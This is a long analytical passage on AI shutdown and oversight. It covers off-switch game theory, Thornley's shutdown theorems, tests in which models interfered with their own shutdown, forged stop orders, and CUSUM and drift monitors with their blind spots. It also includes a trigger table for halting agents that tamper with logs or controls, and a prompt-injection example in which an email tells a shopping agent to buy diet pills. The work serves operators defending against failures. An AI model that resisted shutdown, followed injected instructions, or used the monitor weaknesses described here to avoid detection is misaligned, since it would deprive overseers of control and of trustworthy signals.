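The post itself makes smaller changes to the game and shows that an agent may stop deferring if the game repeats, if the person makes mistakes or if her answer costs something. In the invoice example, if an employee's time costs more than 2 per decision, even a faultless employee isn't worth consulting. The post suggests treating acceptance of correction as a matter of degree, because an agent that defers imperfectly might still avoid the worst outcomes.

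Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that the agent in their game can learn about U only from the person at the switch. If it can find out in some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, look up the answer and then decide. Suppose a supplier database identifies fraud with a 1 per cent error rate. Relying on the database is worth 8.89, more than the 8.45 from waiting for the employee, who errs 5 per cent of the time. But this comparison assumes that the agent is right about the database, and the switch is meant for cases where the agent is wrong.

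The agent and the person may also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an agent's best choice can be not to defer, even to a perfectly rational human. For example, if the agent has seen proof that a supplier changed banks but a sensible employee sees only unfamiliar account details, the employee will stop a legitimate payment.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) challenges the premise that the agent will value the person's information. An agent might not value learning, and even one that does might not learn what people prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) answers several criticisms of this kind. It models the human as fallible and proves that the agent will then defer only if it represents its own uncertainty. The paper leaves open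 whether a real agent would update its beliefs as the theory requires.

They also identify a source of error that isn't really the person's fault. Companies often train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, but don't let people say that two answers are incomparable. Someone forced to choose between such answers may choose differently on another day, so she will appear unreliable in the agent's model. In the invoice example, this would raise e and give the agent more reason to go ahead without her.

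### What interruptions teach a learning agent

The agent considered so far makes only one decision. An agent that learns by trial and error can also learn from being stopped, and may learn to avoid situations in which people tend to stop it.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise it, the paper treats a stop as an interruption that forces the agent to change its policy, its rule for choosing actions. If interruptions are not too frequent, "off-policy" learning methods, which can learn about one policy while following another, arrive at the same policy as they would have without interruptions.

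Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, show the difference. Both estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and both update that estimate using the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next step. Q-learning bases the next step's value on the best action available, whether or not the agent took it, while Sarsa, which is "on-policy", uses the action the agent actually took.

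Suppose a payment agent can send each invoice through a channel that staff monitor or one they don't. A payment earns a reward of 10 in the monitored channel, but half the time staff interrupt and make the agent stand by, which earns 0. In the other channel, a payment earns 8 and nobody interrupts. Sarsa averages over what happened and values the monitored channel at 5, so the agent learns to use the unmonitored one. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the monitored channel, which is paying, so it values that channel at 10 and the agent keeps using it.

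If the log records an interruption as the agent choosing to pay and receiving nothing, Q-learning too will lower its estimate of the monitored channel's value. The log has to record that the agent stood by. The limit on how often staff can interrupt the agent also matters, because an agent interrupted every time would never learn what a payment through that channel earns.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" shows that stopping an agent need not distort what it learns. This result is narrower than the title suggests, because an agent that has learned an undistorted policy may still disable its switch if that policy favours doing so. The off-switch game addresses this problem.

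### The shutdown problem

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction. It should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures such as a stop button, and preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

Researchers have examined adjusting the agent's goal so that shutting down scores as well as carrying on. If a payment agent expects a score of 7 from continuing, for example, it receives a credit of 7 for stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this at best makes the agent indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working.

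In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley reduced the problem to three conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He then proved three theorems about how hard it is to meet all three conditions.

Thorstad sets out the first in detail. Suppose an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. It values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and the chance of a press is 50 per cent if it does nothing. Leaving the button alone is then worth 7, while cutting the chance of a press to 10 per cent, if the agent can, is worth 9.4. If it valued shutting down more than carrying on, it would try to bring the press about instead. Under the theorem's six assumptions, any agent with a preference either way will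 interfere. Most of these assumptions are standard consistency requirements, for example that an agent which prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

An agent with no preference either way would avoid this problem, but Thornley's second theorem largely rules one out. As Benavoli and colleagues explain it, an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often prefer one side or the other. Under the third theorem, an agent that cares about the future may give something up now to control the button later. In the example above, it would sacrifice up to 2.4.

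Thorstad accepts the proof but disputes what it implies about danger. He challenges the sixth assumption, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. A dog prefers eating what it finds on a walk, yet drops it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent might prefer to carry on until someone asks it to stop. A request to stop is also evidence of harm that the agent may have missed, much as in the off-switch game. Thorstad grants that agents won't always do what people want, but argues that it is a much larger step to suppose they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

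Thorstad has a similar complaint about a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, and conclude that most such goals would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that, on that assumption, a model that had learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one. Models generalise imperfectly, but better than this assumption implies.

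Thorstad's objections matter more to arguments about human extinction than to an operator's planning, because a company can lose a lot of money to an agent that is merely slow to comply with a shutdown command.

### Designing an agent that accepts the order

Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking the stop order above everything else. They start with a fixed bonus for obeying it. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task the agent completes is worth 7. Obeying is worth more than completing 14 tasks (98) but less than completing 15 (105). Any finite bonus fails once there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus fails because infinity plus 7 is no larger than infinity plus 3, so the totals no longer rank a good task above a poor one.

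Benavoli and colleagues propose a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares actions by whether they comply with the current instruction, to stop or to stay on, and compares the value of the tasks only if they tie. No number of tasks can then outweigh the instruction, and the agent can still choose between tasks while it runs. They leave implementing this in a real system to future work. They warn that an agent may fail to learn the ranking from examples of human choices, particularly if the examples don't record whether the person wanted it to stop. They also note that the surrounding infrastructure has to bring the system to a safe state once the agent complies.

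Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes a similar approach with five ranked components: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and the task. He claims it is the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, with guarantees that hold over several rounds and when the agent sees only part of the situation. The guarantees apply only to agents that have those five values in that order, and nobody yet knows how to ensure this in a large trained model.

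Another proposal, which builds on Thornley's work, removes the agent's preference for a longer run. The agent ranks runs of the same length but is neutral between short and long ones. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in simple grid games, where the agents collected coins and could lengthen the game by reaching a button. The agents scored close to the maximum both for neutrality and for collecting coins in the time they had.

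Thorstad objects that a neutral agent wastes opportunities. If a short game yields one coin and a long game two, an ordinary agent always extends the game and gets two, while a neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 instead of 100. Its usefulness score would still be perfect, because the score compares its results only with the best possible result for each game length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

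Conitzer's proposal deliberately breaks Thornley's second condition by making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second choice. The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, sealed environments that limit what it can affect, with an off button between them. The inner sandbox would be weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it and reach the button. For instance, an AI that gained unrestricted web access could visit a particular page and be shut down at once. A weaker AI would be unable to reach the button, so it would get on with its work.

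This method guarantees safety only if the designers anticipate every dangerous ability, abilities grow without sudden jumps, the AI presses the button as soon as it can, and people then stop building stronger AIs. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. He worries that an AI might take drastic measures to ensure its shutdown, and that operators would respond each time by making the inner sandbox harder to escape. Applying the method directly to a current language model might also produce an assistant that spends its time trying to switch itself off. Conitzer offers the method as one safeguard among others.

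### What the tests can and can't tell an operator

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some leading models interfered with their own shutdown in some situations. Thorstad considers a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive. It tested thirteen models, but on only one kind of task, and nothing serious depended on whether they stopped. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, most of the remaining interference came from a single model.

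Thorstad cites follow-up work by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind, in which the interference disappeared from three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply. So at least some of the interference may have come from confusion between the instructions to finish the task and to stop. An operator can reduce that confusion with little effort by stating in advance which instruction takes priority and how to comply.

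Conitzer warns that training may produce a system that appears to pursue the right goal but doesn't do so outside the situations its evaluators examined. Good results from testing a model are also weak evidence of how it will behave in a particular application, where different instructions and tools may change what it does. Operators therefore have a reason to try the stop order on their own systems.

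### Stop orders from the wrong person

An agent can also be too obedient, like the one that shut itself down for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. Making agents more willing to stop doesn't prevent this and may make it worse. In the lexicographic scheme, for example, the instruction to stop outranks every task, and the model assumes that the right person sent it.

The off-switch game shows why forged orders also weaken the case for obeying genuine ones. Suppose the payment agent waits for a faultless employee, but with probability q an impostor stops the payment whether or not the invoice is genuine. Waiting is then worth 9(1 − q), which falls below 7 once q exceeds 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Like the lightning strike, the impostor's order carries no information about the invoice. Checking who sent an order restores its value as evidence.

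The gateway can make this check by requiring a cryptographic signature from a key that only authorised staff hold. How strict the check should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For the payment agent, rejecting a genuine halt order lets money go to the wrong accounts, which is worse than the delay to some suppliers that a forged order would cause. It therefore makes sense to let many employees pause payments easily but require stronger proof before anyone restarts them. Where a halt can itself do damage, as with a cooling system, even a pause needs a careful check.

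Limiting stop orders to blocking new actions also helps. An impostor who gets one accepted can then interrupt the system, but the operator keeps its files and its control of the system.

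## On what signs should an operator halt the system?

An operator that can stop its software and tell a genuine stop order from a forged one still has to decide when to give the order. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports the launch of a commercial kill switch. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objected that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

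Perez contrasts false halts with the opposite failure, in which nobody stops a system that ought to be stopped. A more sensitive trigger means fewer missed halts but more false ones, so the right setting depends on what each would cost. (People also leave a switch unpressed when the danger is obvious, which no choice of trigger will cure.)

### What waiting costs

Suppose a retailer's agent pays 1,200 refunds an hour, averaging 40 euros each. Something looks wrong, and staff need three hours to find out whether there is a fault. They can halt the agent while they investigate, or leave it running.

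Halting costs 1,500 euros whether or not there is a fault, mostly in staff time and lost goodwill. Call this C. Leaving the agent running costs nothing if it is healthy. If it is faulty, suppose that 5 per cent of its refunds are wrong. That makes 60 wrong refunds an hour, so the harm per hour, h, is 2,400 euros. Over the diagnosis time T of three hours it comes to 7,200 euros. If p is the probability of a fault, leaving the agent running costs p × h × T on average, and the operator should halt when

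p × h × T > C.

Here 7,200p exceeds 1,500 once p is above 0.21, so a one-in-four suspicion that the agent is faulty is enough for staff to halt it, even though a fault is less likely than not.

The threshold depends heavily on the circumstances. It rises to 0.63 if an engineer can settle the question in an hour, and falls to 0.05 if the trouble starts on a Friday evening and nobody can look for twelve hours. It doubles to 0.42 if the retailer usually recovers half of what it wrongly pays out. The rule also assumes that staff can diagnose a stopped agent as quickly as a running one, which isn't true of faults that appear only under live traffic.

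The hardest number to estimate is p, but records help. Suppose the retailer finds a fault on one day in 100, and the pattern staff have just noticed is 30 times as likely on a day with a fault as on a day without one. The odds of a fault rise from 1:99 to 30:99, so p is 30/129, or 0.23, which is just high enough to justify halting.

### Losses that an average hides

The calculation so far counts only wrong refunds. Suppose that one fault in 50 would also lead the agent to send customers' bank details to a stranger, at a cost of 5 million euros. This adds 100,000 euros to the average cost of leaving a faulty agent running, bringing it to 107,200 euros, and lowers the threshold from 0.21 to 0.014. The data leak accounts for 93 per cent of the expected loss, even though most faults would not cause one. An estimate of h based on last month's wrong refunds would omit this risk.

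The rule is little help if nobody can put an upper limit on the loss. Doubling the 5 million roughly halves the threshold, so the answer depends on whatever worst case someone assumed. The rule also relies on averages, which suit a company that will face the same risk many times, but a company bankrupted by one loss has no chance to recover it later.

Irreversible harm is a reason to halt earlier than the formula suggests, even when the loss has a known limit. An operator that halts loses 1,500 euros but can restart the next day with more information, while one that keeps running can't undo a leak of customer data. The formula leaves out the value of being able to change course. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise operators to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The averaging rule is adequate for an ordinary refund, but a single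 credible sign should be enough to halt when the action is deleting records or disclosing personal data.

If stopping a system can itself do damage, as with a cooling system, the same argument counts against a halt, because C then also has a worst case.

Harm can also speed up while staff investigate. If wrong refunds doubled every hour, three hours of them would cost 16,800 euros instead of 7,200, and the threshold would be 0.09.

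### Telling a fault from ordinary variation

Even a healthy agent makes mistakes, and it makes them irregularly. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, partly because a model's output is random to some degree. One strange refund is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Suppose that 1 per cent of refunds are wrong when nothing is broken and 5 per cent when something is. (Strictly, a fault is then to blame only for the extra 4 points, which raises the halting threshold from 0.21 to 0.26.)

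A simple alarm might go off whenever three or more of the last 100 refunds were wrong. At 1,200 refunds an hour, 100 refunds take five minutes. A healthy agent makes three or more errors in about 8 per cent of such blocks by chance, so if it works round the clock it would set off about 23 false alarms a day. Counting errors over a full hour avoids nearly all of these, because a healthy agent makes about 12 errors an hour and a faulty one about 60. But by the end of that hour, a faulty agent has wrongly paid out 2,400 euros.

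CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", does better by letting the evidence decide how long to wait. *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page, and the version for counting errors to Reynolds and Stoumbos in 1999. A monitor keeps a running score:

S₀ = 0, Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ).

Zᵢ is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the latest result if there is a fault and its probability if there isn't. A wrong refund adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 to the score, and a correct one adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a chosen threshold b. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same rule to detect when a model's reasoning has settled on an answer.

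One error raises the score as much as 39 correct refunds lower it. A healthy agent makes about one error in 100, so its score keeps falling back to zero, while a faulty one makes one in 20 and its score climbs. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the score starts at zero. An error raises it to 1.61, and 20 correct refunds lower it to 0.78. Another error raises it to 2.39, and ten correct refunds lower it to 1.98. Two errors in a row then raise it to 5.20, which sets off the alarm after four errors in 34 refunds.

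The reset at zero keeps an agent's good record from delaying the alarm. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, explains that without the reset the score would keep falling for as long as all was well. A new fault would then have to make up for that whole decline before the alarm could go off.

The choice of b trades false halts against delay. For the refund agent, the approximate averages are as follows.

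| Threshold b | Refunds between false alarms | Time between false alarms | Refunds from fault to alarm | Wrongly paid by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 8.5 hours | 112 | €220 |
| 7 | 75,000 | 2.6 days | 160 | €320 |
| 10 | 1.5 million | 50 days | 233 | €470 |

Raising the threshold by 1 multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but delays a true alarm by only 24 refunds, or a little over a minute. If every alarm led to a 1,500-euro halt, false halts would cost the retailer more than 4,000 euros a day at a threshold of 5 and about 30 euros a day at a threshold of 10. Each real fault would cost an extra 250 euros at the higher threshold.

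These figures assume that errors occur independently and that staff know at once whether each refund was right. The second assumption is seldom true. If staff check one refund in ten, a threshold of 7 takes 1,600 refunds to reach, which is 80 minutes and 3,200 euros. If the retailer learns of errors only from customers' complaints, the alarm may come days late. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests tracking other quantities in the same way, such as how often people correct the system's output or the error rate for one group of users, and some of these are available sooner.

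The baseline error rate also has to be accurate. If the healthy agent's true error rate were 2.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, its score would not tend to fall and would eventually cross any threshold, even though nothing was wrong.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested CUSUM on 2,823 recorded agent runs. His monitor learns from healthy runs to predict each step from the earlier ones, using the text the agent produces, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the tools it calls. The difference between each step and its prediction feeds into a CUSUM score, with the threshold set so that only a chosen share of healthy runs would cross it. Across deployments, the monitor caught between 48 and 100 per cent of agents stuck in a loop. It caught at most 20 per cent of those working from the wrong document, because an agent can process the wrong document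 normally.

The monitor also had to be recalibrated for each deployment. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it raised false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs and was little better than chance at ranking failing runs above healthy ones. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked them correctly 88.5 per cent of the time. An operator that changes its model should therefore recalibrate the monitor before relying on its thresholds.

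In practice, detection can also take far longer than the theoretical minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied a CUSUM to the text of single answers to find where a model starts making things up. With false alarms held at 1 per cent, the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens (words or fragments of words). The monitor took 11 to 13 tokens on average, counting only the cases it caught.

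### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose a different monitor examines whole runs of an agent. It flags 95 per cent of bad runs and 1 per cent of good ones, and one run in 10,000 is bad. In a million runs, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Of its 10,094 alarms, 95 (0.94 per cent) are true.

After the alarm, a bad run is 94 times as likely as before, but p is still only 0.0094, far below the 0.21 needed to halt the refund agent. The alarm may still justify a smaller step, such as holding one run for review. If holding the run costs 3 euros and a bad run would cost 1,000, the threshold for holding it is 0.003, which is well below p. A narrow halt has a small C, so it can be justified by much weaker evidence than a halt of the whole system.

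To justify the larger halt with the same detection rate, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one good run in 2,800. Alternatively, the operator could require a second monitor to agree. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, 47 per cent of the joint alarms are true. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems, but independence is hard to achieve. *Many Steps into One* cites research showing that language models' errors are correlated, so two monitors built on similar models will probably flag many of the same good runs.

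Checks that involve no statistics suffer less from this problem. Dubey compared his monitor with a program that recalculates an agent's stated total from the results its tools returned. On the same runs, the monitor caught 54 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of healthy runs. The recalculation caught 60 per cent of failures, or 96 per cent when the program also checked that the agent had made every required tool call. It flagged none of 63 healthy runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5 per cent, so the result doesn't show that such a check is good enough for faults as rare as one in 10,000. An equivalent check for the refund agent would compare each refund with what the customer paid. It would catch a 400-euro refund on a 40-euro order, but not a refund to a customer who was owed nothing.

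Published test results can overstate how far an operator should trust an alarm, because the tests contain so many bad runs. The monitor in *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) flagged 36 of 38 bad runs and 4 of 34 good ones, so nine in ten alarms were true. If one run in 10,000 were bad, the same rates would make about one alarm in 1,250 true.

The absence of an alarm from a monitor is also weak evidence that no sabotage is happening. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its automated monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 against 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. Suppose staff put the chance of sabotage at 10 per cent and their monitor catches half of all cases. If it raises no alarm, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent.

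### Drift in which every step looks harmless

In some failures, no single action is alarming. For example, an agent asked to send colleagues a summary of customer feedback searches the records, reads some emails, saves a working file and sends it out with the customers' details still in it. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this "safety drift". Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has opened, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It then uses these to assign one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

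The researchers ran an agent 357 times on 40 simulated tasks and counted how often it moved from each level to the next. These counts give a table of transition probabilities, P. The chance of a violation within n steps is the relevant entry of Pⁿ, the product of n copies of the table. For example, an agent at the critical level has a 93 per cent chance of staying there at each step and a 7 per cent chance of committing a violation. Over five steps, the chance of a violation is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30 per cent.

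The risk of a violation depended heavily on the kind of task. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps, and one at the elevated level had a 97 per cent chance. In data-handling tasks, the chance was between 56 and 67 per cent whatever the agent's level, and in system administration and debugging it stayed below 5 per cent. The monitor flagged violations an average of 3.7 steps ahead. A language model that judged each step separately caught 53 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 38 per cent of good runs.

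It isn't clear how much of the monitor's accuracy comes from watching the agent's behaviour. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the other 157. Flagging every communication and data-handling run, regardless of behaviour, would have caught 97 per cent of the violations and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the runs without violations. On a smaller test set, the monitor caught 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the runs without them.

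Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their classifier detects when an agent sends an email after opening sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed that data first, so some of the recorded violations may have been harmless. Their finding that every agent eventually commits a violation if left alone also follows largely from the design, since the levels of data exposure and tool use can only rise. The study does support setting different thresholds for different tasks and paying attention when an agent has both sensitive data and an outgoing channel, before it sends anything.

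Forecasts of risk are less dependable the further ahead they look. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict the risks ahead in recorded runs. Overall accuracy often held up as the models looked further ahead, because most steps are harmless and "no risk" is usually correct. But after the first step, several of the models caught a much smaller share of the risky steps.

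In a related kind of drift, an agent declines a task and then starts work on it anyway. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) found that several models refused a malicious request in text, then gathered information for it or even made changes. The application had not treated the refusal as the end of the task, so it kept prompting the model for a next step. The application can prevent this by ending the run when the model refuses.

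Drift may also take months. The score of a CUSUM tuned to detect a rise from 1 to 5 per cent tends to fall while the error rate is below 2.5 per cent. If the refund agent's error rate rises to 2 per cent and stays there, the retailer loses an extra 11,500 euros a day, and any alarm will be due to chance. A second score, tuned to a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, can detect this smaller change. It adds 0.69 for each error and subtracts 0.010 for each success. Staff should compare both scores with a fixed baseline, because one recalculated each month from the month before would shift along with a slow decline and could hide it.

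### Halting or steering

When a check fails, the program can block only that action and tell the agent what to do instead, which is known as steering and is milder than halting. According to the Finnish technology outlet ETN, the security company Check Point, which has an interest in the matter, says the right response depends on the cause. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, Check Point says the program should halt it automatically, because people can't react at machine speed. The company considers it far more common for an agent to meet an obstacle and try a forbidden tool or delete files to finish its task, and it recommends steering in those cases. It warns that users will find ways around controls that interrupt their work too often.

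The most direct comparison comes from *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that records where each value in a tool call came from and checks it against rules written for the task. In one shopping task, the agent has to reorder a shirt and opens an email containing an instruction to buy diet pills. The rule allows the agent to buy only products from the customer's order history, so the system blocks the purchase.

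They then varied only what happened after a violation. Ending the run at the first violation cut task success by 36.2 per cent. A bare message that the agent had violated a security policy cut it by 10.5 per cent. A message explaining which rule had failed and where to find acceptable data raised it by 6.5 per cent, compared with having no defence. Attacks succeeded close to 0 per cent of the time in all three conditions, so halting the run greatly reduced task success without adding measurable protection.

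That result depends on having rules that cover the attack. Summers and colleagues generated separate rules for each task and corrected a small set of examples by hand. The comparison used only one model and one benchmark. Across their four benchmarks, between 0.2 and 14 per cent of attacks still succeeded. A hijacked agent with unlimited retries can keep looking for an action that no rule covers. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 14 per cent after three attempts and 64 per cent after 20. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) therefore limit the number of retries. After the last one, they permanently block the tool call and send the full history to a person.

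Steering also has drawbacks. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested learned guardrails on a coding agent, which left harmless work unfinished after an intervention in 55 of 300 runs. Zhao and colleagues let predictions of harm block an agent's actions in simulated office work. All four models followed the rules better, but three completed less of their work, and the checks used 6.3 times as many tokens. When the researchers reversed the predictions, so that the agent received the opposite of each warning, one model's safety score rose to 90 out of 100, higher than with correct predictions, while its task completion score fell from 82 to 14. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

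A program can also take a run back a few steps. When Dubey's checks flagged a run, the program returned it to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue. This rescued 45 per cent of failed runs, compared with 16 per cent for trying again, and raised overall success from 52 to 73 per cent. This method suits an agent that is preparing an answer, but not one that has already sent money.

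The main argument for automatic halts is speed. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to reach someone who can judge an alarm, and a faulty refund agent wrongly pays out 800 euros in that time. If a 20-minute pause costs 100 euros, then under the halting rule the program should pause the agent automatically whenever p exceeds 0.125 and let the person decide whether to continue the halt. Not every product allows this. Okta, which sells identity-management software, states that its kill switch for AI agents is manual and that neither policy violations nor anomalous behaviour will trigger it. An operator with such a switch has to include in every estimate of harm the damage done while someone finds an administrator.

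Throttling is often the best first response to a rising error rate. Suppose the retailer caps the agent at 120 refunds an hour, a tenth of the usual number. Even if the agent is faulty, it will wrongly pay out only 720 euros during a three-hour diagnosis, less than the 1,500 euros that a halt costs. Throttling also slows the collection of evidence, because 160 refunds now take 80 minutes instead of eight. It doesn't help when a single action, such as publishing a customer database, can do the damage.

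### A table of triggers

The operator can calculate p × h × T beforehand and write down which signs call for which response, so that the staff member on duty doesn't have to work it out during an incident. The following table lists the signs and responses for the refund agent. Its figures are illustrative, and another system would need its own.

| Sign | Response | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
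| The agent has completed an action outside its granted scope, such as changing a customer's bank details | Halt at once | Program |
| The agent has used a credential that nobody approved for it | Halt at once and revoke the credential | Program |
| The agent has altered or deleted logs, or changed a monitor or stop control | Halt at once | Program |
| The agent has asked to delete logs | Hold the request | A person approves or refuses |
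| A check has blocked a forbidden action | Explain the rule and allow up to three attempts, then halt the run | Program, then a person |
| The CUSUM score for wrong refunds has reached 7 | Throttle to 120 refunds an hour | Program, then a person |
| Total refunds are at twice the usual hourly amount | Throttle to the usual amount | Program, then a person |
| A statistical monitor has flagged one run | Hold that run | A person looks the same day |
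| The agent's stated plan and its actions disagree | Hold that run | A person looks within the hour |
| Errors, costs or the length of runs have crept up over weeks | Keep running | A person investigates |

A healthy agent almost never produces the events that justify an immediate halt, so false alarms are rare even when faults are rare too. These events also show that a control has failed, so the operator no longer knows what else the agent can do, and h has no upper bound. The table therefore separates completed forbidden actions from blocked ones. Blocked attempts are common, as the results of Summers and colleagues suggest, and they show that the control worked.

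Tampering with logs is a reason to halt the system even if nothing else seems wrong, because the logs are the evidence for every other sign on the list. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and running agents where they can't write to the logs.

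Before relying on such a table, staff can test it on several months of past records and count how often each row would have been triggered. A row that would have halted a healthy agent every week needs a higher threshold or a narrower response, while one that would have missed a known failure needs a lower threshold or a different sign. Staff should repeat the test whenever the model, the tools or the kind of task changes, because each can change what counts as normal.

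## How often are failing systems stopped, and why are working switches left unused?

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI, and found that nothing stopped the system in four out of five incidents. This is the fullest evidence on how often failing systems are stopped.

### What stopped the systems that did stop

Perez took 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 and used 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 independently. He dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the remaining 1,213, he recorded what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether anything could have.

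Nothing stopped it in 972 incidents. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 | 14% |
| A technical switch inside the system | 32 | 13% |

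In a typical private decision, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 because it was producing racist posts. Built-in switches have the lowest count, 32, but this doesn't show that they work badly, because a switch that stops a system before it hurts anyone leaves little for a journalist to report. The count would be the same if built-in switches had stopped 640 failing systems and only one stop in 20 had reached the database.

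Perez also defines a stop narrowly, excluding withdrawals made after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop. The rule is hard to apply consistently. He does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, even though it followed a pedestrian's death. He counted contested cases as stops, and excluding them would raise the share of cases without a stop from 80 to about 86 per cent.

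### Missing authority and missing technology

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had the means to stop the system and didn't use it. Those means could be a legal power rather than a switch, so the number of unused switches is smaller. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had put one in place. Perez divides these into 506 cases in which the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use, and 126 in which the technology would first have had to be built.

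His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Researchers documented its errors and racial bias, but American courts kept using it for years, and no institution had the job of suspending it. For missing technology, he cites the Tesla that drove under a white lorry in 2016 because its cameras didn't distinguish the lorry from the bright sky.

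The balance reverses for agents and for physical harm.

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 632 | 506 | 126 | 80% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
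| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Operators of agents may need to worry first about whether a working switch exists at all, but the evidence for this is thin for agents that pay refunds or answer emails. Only six of the 30 agents with no technical means of stopping them were software agents, while 15 were vehicles and eight were robots.

Agents were also stopped more often than non-agentic systems, in 32 per cent of incidents compared with 18 per cent. Perez doesn't know whether this is because institutions are warier of agents or because agents are more dangerous. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped or corrected. One was a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer in 2022, and the other was the Grok chatbot, which in 2025 kept raising a political topic in unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. The records end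 in May 2026, before that summer's incidents.

### How firm the numbers are

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of the retained incidents. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most incidents have the same answer, "nothing", and two careless coders would often agree by luck. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

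κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

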